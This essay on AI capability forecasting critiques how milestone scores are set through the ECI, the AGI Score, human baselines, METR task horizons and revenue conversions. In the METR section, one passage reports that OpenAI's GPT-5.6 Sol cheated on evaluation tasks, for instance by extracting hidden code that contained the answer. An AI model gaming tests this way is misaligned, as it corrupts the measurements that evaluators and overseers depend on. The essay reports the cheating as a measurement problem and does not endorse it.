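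Neither version is a good forecast, because an ability can improve for years before it earns a point. GPT-5 received neither of the two points available for visual reasoning. Yet *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that scores on part of SPACE, a spatial-reasoning test, rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9%. Another improvement of that size could earn both points at once.

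Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI paper, and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by the kind of work they require. They expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with most of them, including vision, hearing, speed and hallucination, but not long-term memory storage. Developers freeze a model after training, so it can't keep learning from experience, and Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. Ten points for memory add as much to the total as ten points for hearing or speed, even though a company can plan improvements to hearing and speed but still has to discover how to add memory.

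Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he writes that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast. The straight line reaches 95% in August 2028, close to his median, but his reasoning is different. A model that can't store new memories can score at most 90%, so his forecast depends on at least half of the memory problem being solved.

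The equal weights are another choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 24% and GPT-5 would score 51%. This would move the straight-line date for the two models a year later, to January 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores instead of the total alone.

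The AGI Score offers a possible top for the ECI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both scales, and a line through the two pairs puts an AGI Score of 100% at an ECI of 184. Epoch's trend reaches that level around the start of 2028, a year before the direct projection. The dates differ because the ECI rose by about 10 points a year between these two models, while its current trend rises by 14.2. The earlier date assumes that faster progress on benchmarks has brought equally fast progress on memory and the other missing abilities, and there are no later AGI Scores to check this.

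### Asking experts what fraction of the distance is behind them

Forecasters tried a looser version of this method before anyone had a list of abilities to score. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI research had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, without noticeable acceleration. He asked other researchers to estimate the same for their own fields. The AI forecasting project AI Impacts lists their answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, including Melanie Mitchell's estimate of 5% for reasoning by analogy.

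The calculation is the same as for the AGI Score. At a constant rate, a field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years for the remaining 90%, and one that covers 5% needs another 380.

Larger surveys gave very different results. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, answers to a 2016 survey of AI researchers imply human-level AI in 2056. Counting only people who had worked in their subfield for at least twenty years moves the date to 2162, and counting only answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole moves it to 2052. The calculation assumes a constant pace of progress, but 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating.

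Experts' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level AI has been covered don't agree with their estimates of when it will arrive. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that surveys put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, although researchers thought that most subfields had covered only 5 or 10% of the remaining distance in twenty years. One explanation she offers is that the few people who answered the question about distance worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

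Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the method fails for a more basic reason. For tasks that AI can barely do, a straight line through near-zero scores can put success decades or even centuries too late. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which became some of the best-known abilities of later models. An expert estimating in 2016 how much of the distance AI had covered would have given these abilities little weight.

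Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough for human intelligence. He estimates that developers can already match the brain's computing power and its training, but not its learning algorithm. Finding a comparable algorithm might take any amount of computation between what the field has used so far and about 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous upper limit for what evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but expects the true figure to be higher. This approach does not require a milestone score, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely.

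The AGI Score improves on Hanson's question by replacing an overall impression with a list of tasks that other people can check. It still assumes that researchers cover the distance to the milestone at a steady speed.

### What ten points of doubt cost

At 14.2 points a year, each ten-point change in the milestone score moves the forecast date by about eight and a half months. A forecaster who believes an expert-level system would score between 180 and 220 therefore has a range from September 2027 to July 2030, even if the current level and the slope are exactly right.

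At 14.2 points a year, a ten-point increase in the milestone score delays the forecast by eight and a half months. To delay an ECI of 200 by as much, the slope would have to fall by almost a quarter, to 10.8 points a year. Ten points is a small uncertainty by comparison. It is less than half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and estimates of Tier 4's difficulty differ by 23 points depending on whether the assumed steepness comes from ARC-AGI or WeirdML. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, the same ten points would move the date by a full year.

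### Expert on tests, able to do the job, transforms the economy

Some of the doubt about the milestone comes from disagreement about what the forecast is for. A system that matches experts on tests may not be able to do their jobs, and one that can do their jobs may take years to change an economy.

An index built from benchmarks is closest to the first of these. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, observes that frontier models remain weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company, which standard tests hardly measure. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction. A score of 100% on their scale describes a very capable educated adult without the specialised knowledge that many jobs require, and they say it doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people,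 including physical ones.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. The delays between these stages vary widely. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption, so past delays are only a rough guide.

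The wording of the target also strongly affects experts' forecasts. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

To forecast a date for economic transformation, it makes more sense to estimate when a capable enough system will exist and then add the adoption delay in years than to allow for the delay by choosing a higher milestone score. At the current slope, a five-year delay would mean adding 71 points. If progress then doubled in speed, those points would take only two and a half years, but companies would not necessarily reorganise their work twice as quickly.

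## Using human test scores to mark expert level

A milestone score is more meaningful when people have taken the same tests as the models and been placed on the same scale. A comment under Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, noted that the index had no human baseline, meaning the score of a defined group of people on a benchmark also given to AI models. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* supplied several. It concluded that AI models overtook domain experts on technical and scientific tests in 2025, and projected that models will overtake the best human performers in October 2027.

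### Entering people as if they were models

The equation behind the ECI needs only test-takers, benchmarks and scores, so people can be test-takers too. The lab collected human scores that other researchers had published for the benchmarks in the Rosetta data, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group as if it were another AI model. Refitting the equation then gave every group a capability score.

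The groups follow the rough labels that benchmark papers use. Average humans are non-specialists, such as crowd workers who do small online tasks for pay. Skilled generalists have an advanced education, but not in the subject of the test. Domain experts are PhD-level specialists or expert professionals. A top performer may be a Fields medallist, someone in the top 5% of test-takers, or whoever got the best recorded result. A committee pools the answers of several people.

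ScienceQA consists of school science questions, OSWorld of tasks on a desktop computer, PRBench Finance of tasks modeled on professional finance work, and MATH of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

| Level | Score | Human results behind it | Date the trend crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | February 2024 |
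| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | none given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

The lab dated each level by drawing a straight line through the three best models available at each point in time and finding where the line crosses that level. These dates can therefore differ from when a particular model reached the level. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores exactly 2.54, the domain-expert level, and Epoch AI dates the model's first version to 31 March 2025, but the line reaches that level in May.

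The line rises 3.98 units from December 2022 to October 2027, or 0.82 units a year. At that rate, it would have passed the committee level around November 2025. The strongest model in the lab's data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the lab wrote only that models were approaching that level.

### How few people stand behind each level

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges that most of the groups have only two to four results. Ho and colleagues require at least four results for each AI model. If the same minimum applied to people, only the skilled generalist level would remain in the table.

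The quality of the human scores is also a problem. Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI research in 2025 and found that they weren't rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults in that literature: small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no statement of uncertainty. The scores available to the lab have all of these faults.

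For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students one hour to solve 20 random problems, calculating by hand. They scored 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. The lab set its skilled-generalist level at the lowest score, 8 (40%), which came from a computer science PhD student who didn't like mathematics. The four students without an outstanding competition record averaged 63%, so using their average would have raised that level.

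The lab based its top-performer level on one of the scores of 18 out of 20, from a student with three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The time limit makes the medallist look weaker than they are, since their only mistakes were slips in arithmetic and, according to the paper, an expert with enough time could in theory score 100%. The comparison with models also favours the medallist, whose problems came from all five difficulty levels, while the models' scores are for level 5, the hardest.

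The committee level has a different weakness. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong mathematicians, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%. The 35% in the table counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. Epoch considers 35% too generous because it gives people eight attempts and the model one, and 19% too low because no team had experts in all the advanced subjects.

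The competition contained more research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the two figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment would give OpenAI's o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%. Epoch puts the human baseline "somewhere between 30-50%". The committee's other result, 79.6% on PRBench Finance, is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, not a test score.

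Scores for the same kind of expert on the same test can differ between studies. PhD-level specialists scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond in one study and 69.7% in another. That difference corresponds to 0.13 Rosetta units if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and 0.33 if it is only as steep as WeirdML. At the lab's slope, choosing one study over the other would move a crossing date based on this test by two to five months.

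### What the October 2027 date depends on

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the top-performer date, or five months either way. The lab states that this interval includes uncertainty in the trend line but not in the top-performer level itself. At 0.82 units a year, an error of 0.5 units in the level would move the date by seven months, to March 2027 or May 2028, both outside the published interval.

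An error of that size is plausible because the level of 4.53 appears to come almost entirely from one person's result on one test. That test can't be MATH, on which the three-time gold medallist scored 90% and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024. On MATH alone, the equation would rank the medallist below o1.

The fitted capability can be higher than the MATH score alone implies because the MATH curve is nearly flat at the top. A capability of 4.53 predicts a MATH score close to 100%, only ten percentage points from the real score, so the GeoBench result can raise the estimate without adding much error on MATH.

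The photographs in GeoBench come from maps made for GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a picture was taken. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, models must give coordinates and a country, and they lose more points the further their guess is from the right place. Most models were tested on about 100 photographs from the main map, and some expensive ones on as few as 20. The human score of 90% is a top player's. The lab limits its conclusions to technical and scientific skills, and locating photographs does not seem to be such a skill. October 2027 is therefore better read as an estimate of when the general trend will reach the score of one very good GeoGuessr player.

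A newer comparison suggests that the gap may be much smaller. Georgia Tech researchers gave the same images to four AI models, including GPT-5, and to a human team with the reigning GeoGuessr world champion on it. The team was right 96% of the time and the best model 90% (Georgia Tech, 2026). If the test's steepness is between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the team was 0.2 to 0.5 units ahead of the best model. The lab, by contrast, puts its top performer 1.7 units ahead of GPT-5. If the best model in the test was about as capable as GPT-5 and the true gap was 0.5 units, the lab's line would have crossed the top-performer level in April 2026.

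Changing the test moved the forecast date by a year and a half. The two tests use different images and scoring, so April 2026 is no better a forecast than October 2027.

The slope is also open to question. Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year is a third less than the lab's 0.82. Some of the difference may come from the units. The lab removed several benchmarks, including the one that anchored the scale, and these and other changes moved GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.81. Measuring from GPT-5, which both versions include, is safer. The top-performer level is 1.72 units above GPT-5, or about 41 ECI points, which puts it at an ECI of 191. Epoch's trend line reaches that level in June 2028, eight months after the lab's date and three months after the end of the lab's interval.

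This puts the illustrative milestone of 200 about nine points above the best human performers' score of 191. That comparison doesn't give the milestone a meaning, because the 191 is derived from the 4.53 and has all the same flaws.

### Tests that are easy for people and hard for AI

The lab removed eight benchmarks before fitting the human groups: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most of them test common sense or simple visual reasoning. Benchmark designers made several of them because the tasks were trivial for people but not for AI models.

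Including benchmarks like ARC-AGI distorts the estimate of human ability. AI models struggled with ARC-AGI for years, so its fitted difficulty is high, but crowd workers score 77% on it. That score converts to an ECI of 151, slightly above GPT-5. On the technical tests, the lab's average human has an ECI of only about 96, close to that of Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023.

Neither number describes an average person well. Epoch's trend line passed 151 in September 2025, so AI overtook the average human either then or in December 2022, depending on the test. The gap between the dates is similar for people with more education. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to an ECI of 164 and a crossing date in July 2026. The lab's main analysis gives a date of February 2024 for skilled generalists.

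When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included all the benchmarks, it found that the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. This implausible ranking is mostly due to missing data. Researchers give common-sense tests to crowd workers and science exams to specialists, but rarely give either group the other's tests. The average human therefore had high scores on tests that are hard for AI, while the experts' scores came mainly from exams on which even experts lose marks.

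To check this explanation, the lab filled in some of the missing scores by hand, giving skilled generalists and experts 100% wherever average humans scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. The lab suspects missing data also explains the rest of the anomaly, because it has no scores for average humans on the hard exams.

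More data would probably put the human groups in the right order, but it would not give people and machines a common scale. The equation implies that a more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark. This is roughly true among people. For example, a chemist who can answer doctoral exam questions can also say which of two everyday events happened first. But a model can pass the chemistry exam and fail the everyday question. If a person beats a model on ARC-AGI and loses to it on MMLU, giving each of them a single score cannot reproduce both results.

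Some evidence supports placing people and AI models on a shared scale within one kind of task. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that both fail more often as simple tasks such as addition and anagrams get harder, and that the same measures of difficulty predict failures in both. A shared scale is harder to justify when an index combines different kinds of task, because people's position on it then depends on the mix.

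Removing the eight benchmarks is defensible for measuring technical knowledge, and the lab states this restriction in its summary. But it takes out the tests on which people compare best with AI, which lowers the human levels and makes the crossing dates earlier. The lab said it was working on a version with several separate scales, which would at least let a forecaster estimate a date for each ability. A forecast for "human level" in general would then need all of those dates, and the latest would matter most for jobs that require every ability at once.

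### People at the crossed levels still have jobs

A commenter objected that the study's claims were clearly untrue in some sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The commenter thought the level names hid the real finding, which was that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and that this was already obvious from measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

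Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that, according to the study itself, matching experts on a benchmark does not mean a model can replace them at work. Benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and work that takes weeks. She also defended the result, saying that real experts took these tests with limited time and did worse than the leading models.

The measurement and the objection about employment are both right, because they concern different things. Employment is also a poor test of the measurement, since adoption lags behind capability. But the objection does count against naming the milestone "domain expert". A reader who sees that AI "crossed" that level in May 2025 will think of a working chemist, when the level is based on two GPQA results and an MMLU score that the benchmark's designers estimated. "Scores above PhD-level specialists on GPQA Diamond" is a clumsier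 label, but nobody would mistake it for a claim about chemists' jobs.

### What better baselines would look like

Better reporting is part of the remedy. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. With that information for every result, a forecaster could exclude mismatched results, or at least widen the interval around the expert level.

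The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab asks for people to take tests outside their usual range, with experts taking the easy and medium tests and average participants taking the hard ones. This testing would be cheap compared with training a model, and the results would replace the scores that the lab had to invent.

Romero and colleagues propose a more radical change, which is to define levels by the share of the world's population that could answer a question. If *p* is that share, the level of the question is

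$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A milestone on this scale has a meaning from the start and keeps it when a harder benchmark replaces the old one. There are separate scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, so a model can be ahead of nearly everyone in one and behind most people in another. Early results show AI ranking higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

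Finding *p* is difficult because no one has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from published results for school assessments and general cognitive tests, give a language model a description of the people who took them, and ask it to estimate how the whole world would do. They checked the method by having it predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best versions. That is encouraging for questions that a fair number of people can answer. But perhaps one person in ten thousand succeeds at expert level, and school assessments include very few such people. Estimates at that level depend on the language model's judgement, so for now the method is more useful for defining an expert milestone than for measuring one.

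## Converting index points into task length or revenue

Forecasters can also choose a milestone score by converting index points into a more familiar measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish or the revenue of the company that sells it. The milestone can then be "a month-long software project" instead of an ECI of 176. The forecast date then depends as much on the conversion as on the trend in the index.

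### How METR measures task length

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon was about 110 minutes of human working time, though the model itself may need much less.

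Someone who wants dependable work can use the 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

METR's time-horizon tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the person who would take two hours on a task to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't yet know the project. Horizons in other fields can be very different. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision, and gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

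### The formula in the Rosetta paper

Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon. They fitted a line from the score to the logarithm of the 50% horizon, using a random 60% or so of these models, and kept the rest to check the result. The line gives

$$\text{horizon in minutes}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

where *C* is the score on the Rosetta scale. For GPT-5, at 2.65, the exponent is 5.20 and the horizon is 181 minutes.

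| Model | Rosetta score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | about 3 hours |

Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, so the close agreement is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The formula's largest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is consistent with the Claude models being relatively strong at coding.

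Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85, so the score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A similar fit using GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and high correlations are easier to get by chance with so few points.

The horizon doubles when the exponent in the formula rises by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. That requires a gain of 0.693/3.69, or 0.19 Rosetta units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. At the paper's slope of 0.55 units a year, the frontier horizon doubles every 4.1 months.

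The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about five months, but a footnote showing the calculation gives about four, which is correct for this formula. Five months would require a slope of 0.45, the bottom of the paper's confidence interval. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 150-fold if it doubled every five months and about 440-fold if it doubled every 4.1 months.

### Which weeks the 2028 projection counts

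Ho and colleagues apply the formula to their forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028 and report a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But at 4.4 units the formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours, neither of which matches the reported 17.

The ends of the interval show which kind of week the forecast uses. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65, three years at the lowest slope in the range (0.45 per year) gives 4.00, and the highest slope (0.67) gives 4.66.

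| Rosetta score | Hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 4.40 | 1,900 | 11 | 48 | 17 |
| 4.66 | 5,000 | 30 | 125 | 30 |

Both ends of the range match only if a week is counted as 168 hours. A horizon of 17 such weeks requires a score of about 4.5, so Ho and colleagues probably used a slightly higher central score than the 4.4 in their text. The caption of their forecast chart gives a gain of 1.8 units instead of 1.65. This would explain part of the difference, since it leads to a score of 4.45 and a horizon of 14 weeks.

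METR measures horizons in working time. Seventeen calendar weeks, at 168 hours each, contain as many hours as 71 working weeks of 40 hours, or well over a year of one person's job. A reader who takes the figure to mean four months of a researcher's time underestimates the forecast task length by a factor of four, which is more than eight months of progress at the paper's slope.

### Five points per doubling, but at which success rate?

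A rule of thumb converts ECI points into task length without the Rosetta scale. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam writes that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. A steady gain in points therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles every 4.2 months at Epoch's slope of 14.2 points a year.

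Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Todd based the estimate on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models and the company's own benchmarks.

That is most likely a 50% horizon. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistics blogger abstatisticalconsulting read AECI scores off a chart Anthropic published and fitted them to METR's horizons. The updated fit in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 33.8 hours at 50% success and 4.6 hours at 80%. Todd's range contains the 50% figure. Naam's comparisons, described below, imply 80% horizons of six to nine hours for the latest models, far below 30.

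The two horizons for Mythos Preview differ by a factor of seven, or almost three doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, that is 14 points, or a year of progress. Mixing up the success rates can therefore, alone, make a forecast wrong by a year.

### Past the longest tasks METR can score

When Ho and colleagues fitted their formula, the best models had horizons of around three hours. Their projection of 1,900 hours is about 600 times longer. If the line still passed through GPT-5 but the coefficient were 10% lower than 3.69, the horizon at 4.4 units would be about 1,000 hours, and if it were 10% higher, about 3,700 hours. All three lines fit the existing data almost equally well.

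Better data are hard to get because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable if they were made with the task collection it used until this autumn. By the formula, 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of 161, which is 39 points below the illustrative milestone of 200. Epoch's trend line passed 161 in May 2026.

METR's measurements were already imprecise below the limit, with error bars that have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours. By the formula, that range covers 14 months of progress. The measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code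 that contained the answer. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

This uncertainty led to very different predictions for Mythos Preview. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line to 14 reasoning models with an R² of 0.977 and predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. The first AECI fit had an R² above 0.99 and predicted 40.3 hours. The predictions differ by five months of progress, and METR could not determine which was closer because it reported only that an early version of the model had a horizon above 16 hours.

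The conversion was more accurate for horizons that METR could still measure. The first AECI fit predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR's chart shows about four. An error of that size moves a date by only two months. This result supports using the index to predict the next model's horizon, but it is weak evidence for predictions of horizons a hundred times longer.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and some that call for judgement, to its task collection (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026, as reported in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The longer tasks allow the formula to be checked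 over a wider range, although a line fitted to coding tasks may still fail for work such as designing evaluations.

Lewis's objection to treating index points as an interval scale also applies to hours. He argues in *General capability* that if ability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it, which hardly anyone believes.

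### Shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can now compare the converted horizons with their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

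OpenAI's November follow-up reported that in October, agents working without human help succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam used these results to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates about nine minutes at Google, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The ECI implies horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

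Part of the gap comes from differences in whose working time is estimated. METR's times are for someone new to the project, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task with a METR estimate of ten hours might have an OpenAI estimate of one. Applying the full factor of ten reduces the gaps to about three and four, but ten is the upper estimate, so the true correction is probably smaller.

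The rest may come from the ambiguity and social context that benchmarks leave out, since METR needs tasks with a clear, scorable result. Naam thinks this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems. His conclusion that the charts are wrong is fair if someone reads them as forecasts of workplace performance, but less fair to METR, which has warned that its task times come from people with little context for the work and that its range of tasks is narrow.

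### Whether the gap affects the level or the growth

A constant gap delays every date by the same amount. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 25 ECI points, so the delay is 21 months at the current slope. The table shows the effect for three task lengths. Its last two columns apply the five-point rule from October 2026, one starting at the 8.8 hours implied by the index and the other at Naam's 16 minutes.

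| Task length | 50% horizon, Rosetta formula | 80% horizon, from 8.8 hours | 80% horizon, from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | October 2026 | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |

All nine dates use the same index and slope, but the task length that corresponds to a given score depends on the conversion. The illustrative score of 200, which the trend line reaches in February 2029, would correspond to about 7,000 hours by the Rosetta formula, 870 hours in the middle version and 26 hours in the last.

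Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. If so, the dates in the last column are too early.

OpenAI's two published task bands allow a rough check. In March the success rates were 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, half or less of the October figures. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives an approximate horizon for that month. The index figures below assume the best models were on Epoch's trend line.

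| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, OpenAI's tasks | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 50%, implied by the index | 11 hours | 41 hours | 3.6 times |
| 80%, OpenAI's tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80%, implied by the index | 2.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 3.2 times |

The time horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled about every five months at 50% success, only a little slower than the index implies, but it barely changed at 80% success. Naam's claim about growth therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

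The 80% estimates are also fragile because both task bands have success rates far below 80%, so the curve has to extend well beyond them. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. If the growth since March continued, the horizon would reach a working week in 2030 with the 28-minute estimate and in 2038 with the 16-minute one. Two bands are not enough to narrow this range, but OpenAI's results for shorter tasks should help.

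Changes in what researchers delegate also complicate the comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site ixbt, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The success rates overstate progress if staff learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, but understate it if they handed over harder problems of the same length. The article also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is faster than Epoch's trend, so a slowdown in the index would not explain weak growth on real tasks.

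Older evidence favours a gap in level rather than in rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as unclear measures of success. In an earlier essay on the METR results, Todd notes that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, so they should reach the same horizon on messy work later. He adds that none of those tasks was as messy as novel research. The finding is encouraging for ordinary software work but is a weaker guide to other work.

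The 80% horizon may also be a poor guide because of the tasks that determine it. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that METR's 80% figures increasingly depend on niche tasks that are not typical of software engineering or AI research. A model that does most work well but fails at a few odd tasks gets a short 80% horizon. That would make the index-implied horizon too short, and the true gap with company data even wider.

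The evidence suggests a large gap in level, a substantial part of which is due to the timing method, and leaves open whether growth rates differ. A forecaster interested in real research work should start from company data where they exist and try more than one growth rate. Adding 21 months to a date from the METR conversion is a reasonable first correction for OpenAI only if the growth rates turn out to match.

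### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

Customers pay for work they find useful even if no one can turn it into a benchmark, so the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, added a revenue conversion to its model in 2026. It fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the ECI and found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

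If *R* is revenue at today's score, the revenue after a gain of *g* points is

$$R\times10^{\,g/15}$$

Revenue doubles every 4.5 points on this curve, almost exactly as often as the 50% time horizon does in the Rosetta formula. At Epoch's slope, revenue grows about ninefold a year. It would grow 120-fold as the trend line rises 31.2 points from its December 2026 level to a score of 200. A company that earned $50 billion a year in December 2026 would earn $6 trillion a year in February 2029, roughly a fifth of the American economy.

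Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group assumes it will grow five- to sevenfold a year from now on. They also assume the ECI will rise by 15 points a year, so the same 31.2 points would multiply revenue by only 28 to 57.

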